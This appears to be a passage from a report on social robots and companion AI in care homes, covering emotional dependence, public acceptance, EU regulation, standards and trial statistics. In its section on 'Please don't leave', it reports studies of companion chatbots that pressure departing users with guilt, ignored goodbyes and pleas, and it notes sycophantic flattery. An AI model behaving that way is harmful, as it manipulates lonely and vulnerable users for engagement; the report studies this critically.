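Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in adults by making them feel heard, according to earlier experiments cited in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). But people who rely on such a chatbot depend on a product that its owner can change. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reported reactions similar to grief, although the app was still available. Those reports don't show how many users felt this way or for how long.

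A physical robot can also disappear for ordinary reasons. Wang and colleagues describe a person with dementia who screamed and went looking for a robotic dog after staff took it away to clean it and change its battery. A care home could keep a second dog to use during maintenance. But if the supplier closed down, a resident might lose her companion for good and be unable to remember why, so the home should plan for that before it introduces a robot.

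Torras's *Ethics of Social Robotics* discusses two slower harms. People who find a robot easy to love may lose the motivation for human relationships, which take more effort. Families may also visit a resident less once they think a robot is providing the care, which could leave her isolated even if she has no interest in the robot. Both are warnings rather than measured effects, and researchers would have to count visits and friendships over several years to test them.

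### "Please don't leave"

The best controlled evidence of emotional pressure comes from programs without bodies. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said goodbye, 200 times with each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some of these replies, for example, appealed to the user's guilt, and others ignored the goodbye.

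The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and produced no manipulative replies, so friendly conversation evidently doesn't require this kind of pressure. This doesn't prove that the other companies told their models to pressure users, because a model that plays a romantic character might become clingy without any instruction. But a company that earns more from longer conversations has little reason to correct the behavior.

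The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built, and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies, chosen at random, and could leave or carry on:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 16 s | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 s | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 s | 1.6 |
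| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 s | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 s | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 s | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of people replied politely, which gave the program another chance to keep them talking.

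An extra minute or so is a small effect, and these were paid participants meeting the companion for the first time. Regular users might learn to ignore the pleas, or might find them harder to refuse. The tactic also reaches heavy users most often. Only 12% to 23% of conversations in three other collections included a goodbye, but the share rose above half in some of the longest. A final experiment found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit an app. That should discourage companies from using them, but it offers less protection to users who have nobody else to talk to.

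*AICompanionBench* (2026) cites a 2025 report in which a third of adolescent users of AI companion apps had felt uncomfortable about something a companion said or did.

De Freitas and colleagues left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so their results can't show whether these assistants put similar pressure on people. They mention a subtler form of influence called sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them. Training on people's preferences encourages it, because people tend to prefer answers that please them.

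### What does a body add?

A robot can physically block a doorway, while a companion app can only describe physical acts such as grabbing someone's arm. Torras argues that robots can influence people more than phones or watches can, because robots can follow their users around and because physical presence is more persuasive.

Having a body may not make a robot more influential in every way. González-Oliveras and colleagues cite research in which people accepted information about equally from computers, robots and other people. A robot that states a wrong medicine dose may therefore be no more convincing than a screen that displays it. De Freitas and colleagues tested only text, so their experiment doesn't show whether a robot's plea to stay would work better than an app's.

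A resident who uses a walking frame would find it harder to leave a tray robot than to close an app. If the robot followed her down the corridor asking for one more chat, she couldn't outpace it. The robot should therefore move away the first time she says goodbye, however she words it, and have a switch she can reach.

### What will people let a robot see and hear?

Mathur, Liang and colleagues surveyed 200 adults in the United States in April 2026 for *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026). Of the respondents, 63.5% agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence. But 72.5% had never used a robot, so their views about robots were mostly guesses.

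The participants rated four services, each provided by a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a robot controlled remotely by a person. They most welcomed an alert when an elderly parent falls at home, followed by directions for someone who looks lost in a hospital, alerts to hospital staff about a patient's distress, and lastly a suggestion to take a break for someone overwhelmed with work. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to seek out a service ranged from 0.71 for a chatbot's fall alert to 0.43 for a remotely controlled robot's suggestion of a break.

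For every service, people expressed more support for it being available to others than willingness to use it themselves, with an average gap of 0.20. Some of them may have had no need for the service. But families asked whether they approve of a companion robot in a care home may be more favorable than residents asked about having one in their own rooms. The survey also told people to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, which is generous to current models.

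When Mathur and colleagues asked participants about risks, 36.5% had no concerns. Reduced human connection and data privacy came up most often, at 16.5% each, followed by overreliance (14%) and misuse of data (11.5%). Another 10% mentioned manipulation, while only 2% mentioned discomfort with a robot's body or a physical malfunction. The participants came from an online survey site, so these percentages don't measure national opinion.

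People were much stricter about recording. In their homes, 76.5% would let an autonomous robot use and store speech during interactions if the data stayed on local storage. No more than 23% accepted any form of continuous recording, and only 4.5% accepted continuous video from a remotely controlled robot with cloud storage. These limits conflict with the service they liked best, because a robot that listens only when someone talks to it can't detect an old man falling in the next room. They also conflict with home humanoids that depend on remote operators.

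A robot could ease the conflict by analysing images on board, sending an alert if it detects a fall, and deleting the images. It would still have to observe visitors and carers who never agreed to be observed. Written inferences can also reveal more than pictures. For example, a list of residents who cry at night would help a good carer support them, but it would also help a dishonest carer exploit them.

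Companies don't always protect such data well. Ross reports in *Texans may want to avoid AI toys this holiday season* that one maker of AI toys left thousands of children's recorded conversations in an unsecured database. According to ConsumerAffairs, another toy's camera took pictures unexpectedly even with its "Minor Mode" on. Curio, which makes Gabbo, told KTVU that it keeps transcripts for 90 days unless someone asks it to delete them sooner (*Experts warn against AI toys for kids*). The tray robot needs information about a resident's unsteadiness only while passing her, so it could keep no record of her.

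### Does a robot that seems to care deceive anyone?

Wang and colleagues describe a long disagreement among philosophers about whether social robots deceive people. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that creating an illusion of mental states is deceptive, because robots have no thoughts or experiences. Sorell and Draper argue that a robot deceives people only if its design leads them to believe it is a real human or animal. Under the first definition, a purring robotic cat deceives even the owner who changes its batteries, while under the second it doesn't deceive a resident who knows it is a machine but thinks it loves her.

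For safety, a more useful question may be whether a resident would act differently if she knew the truth about the robot cat. If she strokes it and feels calmer, her mistake does her little harm. But if she stops going to the dining room because she thinks the cat would be lonely, she loses company and perhaps meals.

Defenders of comforting illusions can point out that good care already includes some untruths. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife, who had dementia, became upset whenever he said goodbye. He began telling her he was going shopping, which reassured her that he would soon be back. Torras writes that human carers sometimes simulate affection, and that robots might be allowed to do so in similar circumstances.

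But the husband knew his wife and could stop if the story began to upset her. A robot may give the same performance to everyone, and its maker may profit if people grow attached. Wang and colleagues accept that large therapeutic benefits could outweigh the deception, but ask who should decide whether they do and whose interests might shape that decision. Many people with mild dementia could help decide, since they can still describe what they want.

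Plain, machine-like design avoids some of these problems. Torras cites a widely accepted principle that a robot should be recognizable as a machine, and Wang and colleagues suggest that visibly mechanical features could help to break a harmful illusion. But breaking the illusion may also remove some of the comfort. Plain design also has a limited effect, since people explained a robot's behavior mostly by mental states even when it looked like a column with a gripper. In *Human-robot dynamics*, Boch and Thomas describe an experiment in which people hesitated longer to hit a tiny robotic toy when researchers had introduced it in human terms. Staff who tell a resident that the robot "has missed you" could therefore undo the effect of a plain casing.

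Designers can still separate signals about what a robot will do from signals of emotion. The tray robot has to show that it is waiting, but it can do that without looking pleased to see anyone. Torras mentions a field study by Dautenhahn and colleagues in which people cared far more about humanlike communication than about humanlike appearance or behaviour. A plain robot that speaks clearly would suit that preference, and its errors would be less likely to seem rude, as the expressive Pepper's did.

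A companion robot is a harder case because simulated affection is much of what it offers. A care home that wants one could first ask residents whether they would like it, introduce it honestly, and watch whether anyone who has it starts spending less time with other people.

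## What do standards and laws require, and how could social competence be tested?

No law or standard sets a pass mark for a robot's social competence. European machinery law comes closest, because from January 2027 it will require some self-learning machines to respond to people appropriately. Tests before release could catch many social failures, but no trial of a practical size can show that serious harm is rare. A care home, for example, would therefore have to introduce a robot in stages and keep checking it.

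### Europe's rule about responding to people

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a machinery directive from 2006. Manufacturers will have to meet its health and safety requirements before they sell a machine like the tray robot in the EU. It does not cover cars, or household appliances for domestic use that fall under certain other product laws. Lawyers could easily disagree about whether a humanoid robot for private homes counts as a household appliance.

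One requirement deals directly with social skill and applies, where relevant, to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Manufacturers must adapt such a machine to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement. The machine must also tell operators what it will do and why, in a way they can understand.

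The regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. In the care home, that includes the carer who loads the trays. The resident with the walking frame is only an "exposed person", meaning someone in an area where the machine could harm her. The robot therefore has to tell the carer its plans but apparently not the resident, who has more need to know them. The whole requirement also appears in a list about the operator's discomfort and stress, so a manufacturer could argue that even the duty to respond appropriately doesn't extend to residents.

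Another requirement, on moving parts, protects her better. Manufacturers must prevent dangerous contact and address the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. Their measures must suit how people and machines share the space, even where the two aren't working together. Because this requirement doesn't mention operators, a robot that kept startling residents could violate it without touching anyone, though the regulation doesn't specify how much stress is too much.

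The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. A robot that keeps learning in the care home clearly qualifies. If the robot's model stopped learning at the factory, its manufacturer might argue that the rule about responding to people doesn't apply.

The general duties are firmer. A manufacturer must remove hazards through design where it can, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about any remaining risk, so a warning sign can't excuse a hard edge that could have been designed out. It must also allow for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as residents leaning on a waist-high robot even if the manual tells them not to. However, where current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible. This exception could excuse many failures of social judgement, since models do poorly on tests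 of it.

### Reading emotions at work and at school

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the main reason is that workers and students have little power to refuse. Lawmakers also doubted that the technology was reliable or worked equally well for different people. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives two examples of banned systems in *Prohibited practices*: systems that use webcams and voice recognition to track call-centre employees' anger, and AI that monitors students' attention. A classroom robot that watched for boredom would therefore probably be illegal.

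A care home is a workplace for the carers and a home for the residents. Under the AI Act, a robot there is not allowed to infer from a carer's face that she is annoyed. It may infer that a resident is frightened, but the system then counts as high-risk, which brings extra duties. The same camera would record both people. The European Commission's guidelines discuss a similar case, in which a system meant for customers could also pick up employees' emotions, and call for safeguards against tracking the employees. The robot would have to ignore the faces of staff, which means it would first have to recognise who is staff.

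The ban still allows some useful robots. It covers inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements, but not from written text. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, so a robot may look for them. It may also detect a frown or a raised voice, provided it doesn't infer an emotion from it.

The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but under the guidelines it is interpreted narrowly and excludes general monitoring for stress or burnout. It might cover a robot that stopped because a carer looked alarmed at seeing a resident on a wet floor, but it would not cover a robot that kept a list of irritable carers.

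The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes systems that infer *intentions* from biometric data, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban also covers intentions, and reports that the Dutch data protection authority thinks it does. The Forum's examples of intentions include an employee's plan to resign, detected from her face during meetings. A robot that predicts from a resident's gait and gaze that she will turn into her room is also inferring an intention from her body, so on a literal reading, ordinary social navigation could count as emotion recognition. A robot that tracked only her position on the floor might avoid the problem, but its predictions would be worse.

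### When the AI rules start

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply that August. Standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. The main dates for robots are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
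| January 2027 | The machinery regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in the AI Act, including permitted emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product |

The amendment exempts machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to the machinery regulation by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements on matters such as record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. A separate program that reads residents' moods and has no part in the robot's safety system should still come under the AI Act.

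If a company puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the Act's deadline, it may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major design changes, even when a care home using the system would want them to keep fixing it. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

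### Standards for service robots

Companies don't have to follow ISO standards, but many do, because a standard turns a vague legal duty into something an engineer can check. The main one for the tray robot is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting formal approval in mid-2026. It covers personal and commercial service robots, but not industrial or medical ones.

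The draft that ISO put to a vote in 2024 has sections on mental stress, autonomous decisions, people's awareness of the robot and how the robot indicates its status. The section on awareness is about one page long, while the one on robot motion is about eight. Page counts are a crude measure, but Sárosi's review of humanoid safety studies found a similar emphasis on physical safety.

The draft also has an annex linking its clauses to the EU machinery regulation. If the EU formally recognises a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. If the EU recognises this one, its page on awareness could largely determine what a robot has to do to make itself noticed.

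Humanoids need additional safety requirements because they can fall over when their power fails. ISO is preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that stay upright by active balancing, and expects to finish it by mid-2028. Manufacturers will probably have sold many thousands of humanoids by then. The standard will be about factories and warehouses, so a care home that bought a humanoid would have to decide how much of it applied around frail residents.

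### Suing afterwards

The United States has no general law that requires companies to prove a service robot is safe before selling it. Federal agencies can act against dangerous products, as the road safety regulator does with driverless taxis, and some cities restrict delivery robots. Most of the pressure on manufacturers comes from product liability law, which lets people sue over injuries from defective products. Bystanders can generally sue as well as buyers.

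An injured person can argue that the robot's design was defective, that the unit was badly made, or that the company failed to warn of a danger. For a design claim, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. If a resident fell while dodging the tray robot, her lawyer could argue that she would not have fallen if the robot had moved over earlier, and could cite the hallway experiments as evidence that engineers know how to build a robot that does so.

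This system doesn't require a definition of social competence in advance, but someone must first be hurt and then prove why, usually with logs that the company holds. Many social failures would never reach a court. A pedestrian who steps into traffic every day to get around a robot has no grounds to sue if she is never hurt.

### Three kinds of evidence

Under any legal system, someone still has to find out whether a robot copes with people. Pagliarani and colleagues call for evidence on physical risk, on whether people can anticipate what the robot will do, and on whether their expectations match its abilities. They would gather all of it with the intended users in the intended setting, and wouldn't combine the results into a single score.

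For physical risk, testers should check whether the robot hits anyone and whether its caution is realistic. The real safety margin should rarely fall below the robot's pessimistic estimate. If the estimate is supposed to be wrong at most 1% of the time, the real margin should be worse than predicted in no more than about 3 of 300 trials. If that happens in 20, the robot is overconfident, even if nobody got hurt. Testers should also record how quickly the robot returns to a safe state after something goes wrong.

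To measure whether people can anticipate the robot, researchers first ask them to demonstrate how they think it should move. They then build a statistical model of those expectations and score the robot's actual path:

predictability = (1/N) × log P(path | goal)

N is the number of steps in the path, so the score is an average per step. Researchers use people's corrections to refine the model, because a movement people would interrupt is evidently not one they expected. The researchers then have to check the model on new people, since nurses and visitors may expect different things.

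An average score can hide a single alarming movement. Suppose the model gives nine steps of a ten-step path a probability of 50% each and the tenth, a sudden lurch, a probability of 0.1%. The path gets the same score as one in which every step has a probability of 27%, which would look slightly odd throughout but might not frighten anyone. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials and recommend reporting extreme behaviour separately.

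To test expectations, testers can ask people what they think the robot can do and compare the answers with its measured performance. If the tray robot detects an outstretched arm from 2 metres, and half the residents guess 1 metre while the other half guess 3, the average guess is right even though every resident is wrong. Those who guessed 3 metres are in more danger, so testers should count overestimates and underestimates separately. They should also check whether people notice differences in ability, because someone who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds 60% or 90% of the time isn't using the evidence she has.

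How people behave with a robot matters more than how they rate it. Pagliarani and colleagues cite a study in which people carried out irreversible or privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy. Their ratings alone would have suggested that they were being cautious. Pagliarani and colleagues also want tests to include repeated sessions, because novelty wears off over weeks and people may relax most after many uneventful encounters.

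The framework doesn't specify which results are good enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, by Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, gives more specific advice. It lists eight qualities to look for: safety, comfort, legibility, politeness, social competency, understanding of others, proactivity and sensitivity to context. The list is useful for designing tests because it separates qualities that a collision count lumps together. For example, a robot that stops abruptly in front of a resident may score well on safety but badly on politeness.

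### A test in the corridor

A trial of the tray robot could start with situations that have already caused trouble for other robots or that the corridor makes likely:

| Situation | Good result | Failure to record |
|---|---|---|
| A resident with a walking frame comes the other way | The robot moves over early and waits | She backs up, squeezes past or lifts the frame |
| She pauses for breath and then walks on | It keeps waiting | It sets off as she does |
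| Someone steps out from behind a laundry trolley | It stops without contact | It touches her, or brakes so abruptly that she stumbles |
| A blind resident approaches | It stops well short and makes itself heard | She finds it with her hand or stick |
| A resident is lying on the floor | It stops and calls staff | It doesn't detect her |
| A carer in a hurry keeps stepping in front of it | It stops every time | It misses once |
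| The fire alarm goes off | It clears the corridor | It gets in anyone's way |

Staff and healthy volunteers should try these tests before frail people do, with a dummy on a walking frame used for the dangerous situations. Once the robot has passed, residents can join, each with a carer beside them who can stop the robot. Residents do eventually need to take part, because healthy volunteers can do most of the avoiding themselves, as in the hallway experiments, and frail residents can't. In a hospital example, Pagliarani and colleagues set separate safety limits for patients, visitors and staff, and use cautious limits whenever the robot can't tell which group someone belongs to.

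Bystanders are difficult to test because briefing people about the robot makes them less like real bystanders. One solution is to ask visitors at the start of a month whether researchers may observe them, without saying which days the robot will be out. For a resident who can't consent, the home would need permission from whoever is legally entitled to decide for her. Carers should also treat her pulling away as a refusal.

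Researchers would then measure how close the robot came, how hard it braked and how forceful any contact was. They would also record who gave way and how early it was clear how the two would pass each other. Afterwards they could ask people what they had expected the robot to do and whether they believed it had seen them. If someone was sure the robot had seen her when it hadn't, researchers should count that as a serious failure, even if she was unharmed.

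The home should write its stopping rules before the trial, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. Testing should stop if the robot touches a person or her walking frame, or if anyone falls near the robot, even if the robot touched nobody. It should not resume until engineers know the cause. For milder failures, the rule should allow for chance. Suppose the home accepts that the robot will yield too late in 2% of encounters, and pauses the trial if this happens at least three times in a block of 50. A robot that really fails 2% of the time has about an 8% chance of triggering the pause in a given block, while one that fails 10% of the time has an 89% chance.

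### What 300 quiet encounters can show

Suppose the robot gets through 300 encounters and harms nobody. The highest rate of harm that is still plausible is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

At 95% confidence, the robot could still be harming someone in about one of every 100 encounters. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of encounters. The care home has 200 encounters a day, which makes the result look less reassuring:

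| Encounters with no harm | Highest plausible rate | In the care home, up to | Time needed in one home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 harms a day | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 harm every 5 days | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 harm every 50 days | 5 months |
| 219,000 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 harm a year | 3 years |

A small trial can also easily miss an unsafe robot. One that harmed someone an average of once per 1,000 encounters would have a 74% chance of completing 300 encounters without harming anyone.

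Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every encounter were independent. If 30 residents each meet the robot ten times, the trial has 300 encounters but only 30 people. If the robot is dangerous only to people who are blind or who use a particular kind of walking frame, the trial can show only that such people make up no more than about a tenth of the population it sampled. A new software version raises a similar doubt, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed.

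Testers can learn more from a small trial by staging dangerous situations. Suppose someone steps out from behind a trolley in one of every 100 real encounters. If the robot harms no one in 300 staged versions, its rate of harm in that situation is probably below 1 in 100, so the situation should cause harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters overall. This works only for situations that testers think of and can stage realistically.

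Testers can also count near misses, which are far more common than injuries. If a robot yields late in 12 of 300 encounters, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 7%, which is precise enough to compare two versions of the software. But a version with fewer late yields isn't necessarily less dangerous, because it might brake earlier for the people it detects and still hit someone it fails to detect.

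### Releasing the robot in stages

No affordable trial can rule out rare harm, so the first months of real use will inevitably be part of the test. Some developers even argue that robots must learn among the public, because no laboratory can reproduce enough different homes, habits and misunderstandings. Their argument has some merit, since people still surprise developers in live encounters, as Wendy Ju warned.

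The objection is that the residents bear the risk while the company gets the data. Releasing the robot gradually greatly reduces that risk. If the robot harms someone in one of every 1,000 encounters, putting it in 200 homes like this one at once would harm about 40 people a day. In its first 300 encounters in a single home, it would probably harm nobody. The supplier could therefore start with one corridor and a carer present, let the robot work alone after a few thousand encounters without incident, and add other homes only after tens of thousands. After any serious failure, the supplier would return to the previous stage.

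A robot can also learn in the field without rewriting its own rules while it works. The European Union's machinery regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules during learning if they could create a hazard. It also requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined task and movement space, and somebody must be able to correct it at any time. A sensible arrangement would let the tray robot collect examples in the corridor while engineers train the next version elsewhere and repeat the staged tests before installing it. The robot could still learn harmless things on the spot, such as which residents want their door knocked on.

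From 2026, European Union law also lets member states permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery before the machinery is sold, under a plan that the company agrees with a national authority. States that permit these tests must ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Before approving a plan, an authority could require it to include stopping rules and frail participants, which a company in a hurry is unlikely to propose itself.

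After release, the home and the supplier need to count uneventful encounters as well as accidents. The machinery regulation will help a little. If software makes safety decisions in a self-evolving machine, the machine must be able to record data about those decisions and keep that data for a year, though only so that authorities can check compliance. For the tray robot, distances, speeds, predictions and braking times would be enough to reconstruct most encounters without pictures of residents. Logs won't show that a resident has started staying in her room at lunchtime to avoid the robot, so a carer needs to notice this and have someone to report it to.
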